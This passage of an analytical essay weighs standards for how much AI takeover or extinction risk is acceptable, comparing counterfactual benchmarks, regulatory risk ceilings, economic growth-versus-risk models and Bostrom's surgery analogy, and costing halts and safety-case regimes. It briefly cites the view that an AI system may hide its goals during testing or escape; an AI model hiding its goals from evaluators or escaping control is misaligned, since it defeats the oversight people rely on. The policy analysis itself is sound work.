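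Few forecasters have published a probability for a binding American law or a worldwide moratorium. The closest figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would block an AI system's first public release by 2030. That would not require a new law, since the European Commission can already keep a model off the EU market, so the forecast is about whether officials will use powers like this one.

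A coordinated halt is probably less likely than Plan A, because governments would have to take all the same steps and give up more. A halt could become the more likely of the two if a disaster frightened leaders into wanting development to stop at once, because they might agree on a ban more quickly than on a schedule for slow progress.

The overall estimate depends more on the missing probability for domestic regulation than on where the chance of Plan A falls within the AI Futures Project's range. On Lifland's figures, raising the chance of Plan A from 5% to 20%, at the expense of an unrestrained race, lowers the overall risk by about 7 percentage points. Raising the chance of serious domestic regulation from 20% to 80%, also at the expense of a race, lowers it by 12 points. Given the elections, the unsettled FRONTIER Act and the president's veto, estimates across most of that 20% to 80%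 range are plausible.

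## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

By Lifland's estimates, serious domestic regulation would lower the risk of an AI takeover by 20 percentage points, to 55%. That is a large reduction, but the remaining risk is far higher than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane. "Meaningful risk reduction" can refer to how much risk a measure removes or to whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and a measure can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

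Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, has admitted to losing sight of the second test. In a 2023 talk, he described how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. He later called his attitude in the talk "way too blasé", because he thought following the plan within ten years would carry a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover. That range had come to feel low because his own estimate had once been much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who were more pessimistic. Conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, reminded him how terrible a risk that high was. He still thought the plan was worth studying, since companies would probably do something riskier.

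Kokotajlo recommends Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse, but he compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His 15% estimate is close to the one-in-six chance that a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet will fire.

With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. (In practice, either everyone would die or nobody would, and a loss of control that people survived would need a different calculation.) A measure that lowers the risk by one point can therefore be very valuable, even if the remaining risk is far too high.

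### Better than the likely alternative

One standard compares a measure with what would happen without it. Shlegeris had in mind a company that fears that, if it holds back, a rival will cause a catastrophe. Suppose that risk is 30%, but the company could lower it to 15% by deploying its own imperfectly tested AI to strengthen computer security and help with alignment. By this standard, the company should deploy the AI, because the risk would be twice as high if it didn't.

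The weakness is that the answer depends on what the decision-maker treats as fixed. If three companies each assume the other two will race, all three can conclude they should race too, even if an agreement would have been far safer. Shlegeris thought coordination might bring the risk down to about 1%. For example, companies could automate research over a decade instead of a year and demand much better evidence of safety than current tests provide. He thought his own plan made sense only after a massive failure of coordination, and that even then companies should look hard for other options.

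This standard works well for someone who can't change what others do, but poorly for a government that can. It also sets no level of risk at which anyone must stop, so a 74% risk passes if the alternative is 75%.

### A fixed ceiling

Regulators of other dangerous technologies often set a limit on risk that doesn't depend on the alternative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for reactors are one severely damaged core per 10,000 years of operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. American and European authorities expect any single failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a one in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public.

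The British limit, applied to extinction over ten years, would allow a total risk of about 0.1%. Kokotajlo's 15% is 150 times higher. But the British limit is for risks to individuals, and regulators are usually stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The same agency considers an accident that kills 50 people at one site intolerable if its probability exceeds one in 5,000 a year. If the limit were inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year, which is far below the natural risk from asteroids and volcanoes and which nobody could show that any powerful technology met.

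Proposals for AI fall between these extremes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested limiting the risk of extinction to around one in 100 million a year. The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the chance of losing control before they build superintelligence, as physicists calculated the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly would have stopped it if that chance had exceeded about three in a million. The safety-case regime's legal limit is also a ceiling on risk, though the AI Futures Project's example allows a total of 40%.

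Limits on AI risk are hard to apply because the risk is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from decades of data on pumps and valves, but an assessor who says that an AI system has a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction is only stating how confident they are. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommended that companies use risk limits mainly to decide which dangerous abilities should trigger safeguards, and base their release decisions on those abilities.

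A ceiling also works best when refusing permission removes the danger. Shutting a reactor prevents it from melting down, but stopping one AI company while its rivals continue may hardly change the risk, or may even raise it. And under a 1% ceiling, a fall in risk from 75% to 40% doesn't count as progress, because both levels are above the limit.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

A third standard weighs the risk against what people would gain by accepting it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who must decide whether to let AI take over economic decisions. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 1.75% a year and AI poses no danger. If the planner agrees and the AI is aligned, consumption grows by 30% a year. If the AI is misaligned, everyone dies at once and the future is worth zero.

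Let W₀ be the value of the slow, safe future and W₁ the value of the fast, aligned one. A gamble with extinction probability p is worth (1 − p) × W₁, so the highest risk the planner will tolerate is:

p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

To get W₀ and W₁, the model adds up the utility of consumption over all future years, with later years discounted by 3% a year. The utility of consuming C times the bare minimum is:

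u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

Here θ is the planner's risk aversion, which determines how fast extra consumption loses value. If θ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility no matter how rich people already are. If θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1), so even unlimited wealth provides only a limited amount of utility.

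The first column of results below comes from the paper. The second applies its formula with a different minimum level of consumption.

| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest tolerable risk | If the minimum is 1% of today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, which they consider realistic and which gives an acceptable risk of 0.28% (misprinted once in the paper as 0.0028%). At that θ, the speed of growth makes little absolute difference. The planner would tolerate a risk of 0.11% if aligned AI brought growth of 5% a year, and 0.30% if it brought 40%.

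The tolerable risk is so low because people in the model are already almost as well off as they could ever be. The published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At that ratio, someone who spends $47,000 a year would find life worth living on anything above $1 a year. With a θ of 1.5, this person already has 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so more consumption could add almost nothing to justify the risk. If life instead loses its value at 1% of today's consumption, the tolerable risk rises more than twentyfold, to 6%.

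The acceptable risk also depends on the discount rate. At 3% a year, the same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the future's total value. At 0.2%, extinction would have to come more than 3,500 years after the takeover.

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk if nobody could stop AI development. Even with a θ of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and a quarter to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction plus a further 1% chance 50 years later. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

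These payments are less extreme than they sound, because they come out of an economy growing by 30% a year. After giving up 87.5% of their consumption, people would be back at today's level in about seven years. The calculation is a good argument for spending much more than the world does now, but it assumes that money can buy complete safety and doesn't measure how much safety the extra money would buy.

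The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. In one example, AI raises growth to 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1%. If θ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of extinction. A more risk-averse planner accepts far less risk. But the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

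### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Longer life is central to Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With aligned superintelligence, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if:

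(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. People could also wait for safety research to lower the risk, while some of them die of other causes. An appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks, with future years of life discounted by 3% a year:

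| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

(The yearly fall is relative, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%.) All three delays in the 10% row end when the risk has fallen to about 15%. It follows from Bostrom's equations that people should launch once the risk reaches:

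(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + d + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence, d is the discount rate and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year from the start. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people are young and unlikely to die soon. Putting 0.8% into the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 15% to about 5%, though that limit would rise somewhat as the people now alive grew older. Other changes to the assumptions would raise the acceptable risk, for example from 15% to 25% if life after superintelligence were twice as good.

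Häggström's more basic objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the analysis leaves out future generations. Bostrom does this deliberately and says he will consider their interests in later work, but it greatly changes the result. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, instead weighs the danger of launching AI against other threats to humanity's survival. Suppose those threats add up to 0.1% a year (an invented figure), aligned superintelligence would end them, and safety research lowers the AI risk by 10% a year. To maximise humanity's chance of survival, people should then wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes about 29 years instead of 2.6.

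Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so sharing safety techniques might sometimes increase the danger by tempting them to launch AI sooner.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient decides about her own operation, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

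In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it to justify acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the paper's perspective as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

His practical advice is more moderate than the 97% suggests. He would move quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most when they can test the actual system. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's view that the system may hide its goals during those tests or escape.

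### What severe restrictions cost

One drawback of a halt is that it delays the benefits of AI. About 62 million people die each year, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals, in expected deaths, roughly 15 months of deaths from all causes. On this crude count, lowering the risk by 35 points would be worth a delay of up to 45 years, even if superintelligence would end all death immediately. The count leaves out the greater number of years that the young would lose in a catastrophe, which would justify a longer delay. It also leaves out how much longer people might live if superintelligence went well, which would justify a shorter one.

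The economic cost of a restriction depends on what it allows. Plan A projects that the economy would roughly double every year during much of its slowdown, so people would still get most of the material benefits. A halt at today's level would give up far more of those benefits, although Kokotajlo thinks that even existing AI would change the world about as much as the internet did, over some 20 years.

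Bostrom also lists political dangers. Enforcing a halt might require such strong government powers that the world drifts towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security, AI development would move into the military, where it would get less public scrutiny and might help someone stage a coup. Countries might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. A tightly enforced worldwide ban could also become permanent, since nobody would be left outside it to resume development. He is less worried about a leading company using its lead to work on safety, because that needs no new enforcement powers and ends when a rival catches up.

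Nobody has measured these dangers, but they belong in the same calculation as the risk from AI. Suppose a halt lowers the risk of AI catastrophe from 40% to 10% but adds a 5% chance of a permanent world dictatorship and a 3% chance of nuclear war. For someone who considers both as bad as extinction, the halt still lowers the total risk by 22 percentage points. If it lowered the AI risk only from 4% to 1%, the total would rise by 5 points. Barnett and Scher would dispute the numbers, since they rate the risk of war under a halt as low. But people who think AI is fairly safe have good reason to be wary of severe restrictions, even if they care just as much about extinction.

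### Is a fall from 75% to 40% a success?

In the AI Futures Project's example, a safety-case regime lowers the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%. If a takeover meant extinction, that would save 2.8 billion lives in expectation and leave 3.2 billion at stake. The verdict depends on the standard:

| Standard | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Better than an unrestrained race | Success |
| Better than a slowdown agreement that would leave a 15% risk | Failure, if the regime takes that agreement's place |
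| A ceiling of 1%, or anything stricter | Failure, and 15% would fail too |
| Growth against extinction, with θ at 1 | Success, because 40% is below the tolerable 45% and 75% is above it |
| Growth against extinction, with θ at 1.5 | Failure, because the limit is 0.28% |
| Longer life against extinction, with the risk falling by 10% a year | An improvement, but people should wait another nine years before launching |

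The last row uses Bostrom's own death rate. With the actual death rate, or with future generations included, the wait would be longer.

Some of these standards suit different decisions. A senator voting on the safety-case law needs to know what will happen if it doesn't pass, and she should vote for it if the alternative is a race. An official who later decides whether a company may train a superintelligence can refuse, so he should ask whether the remaining risk is worth taking at all. The senator can support the law because it lowers the risk to 40% and still hope that the official refuses.
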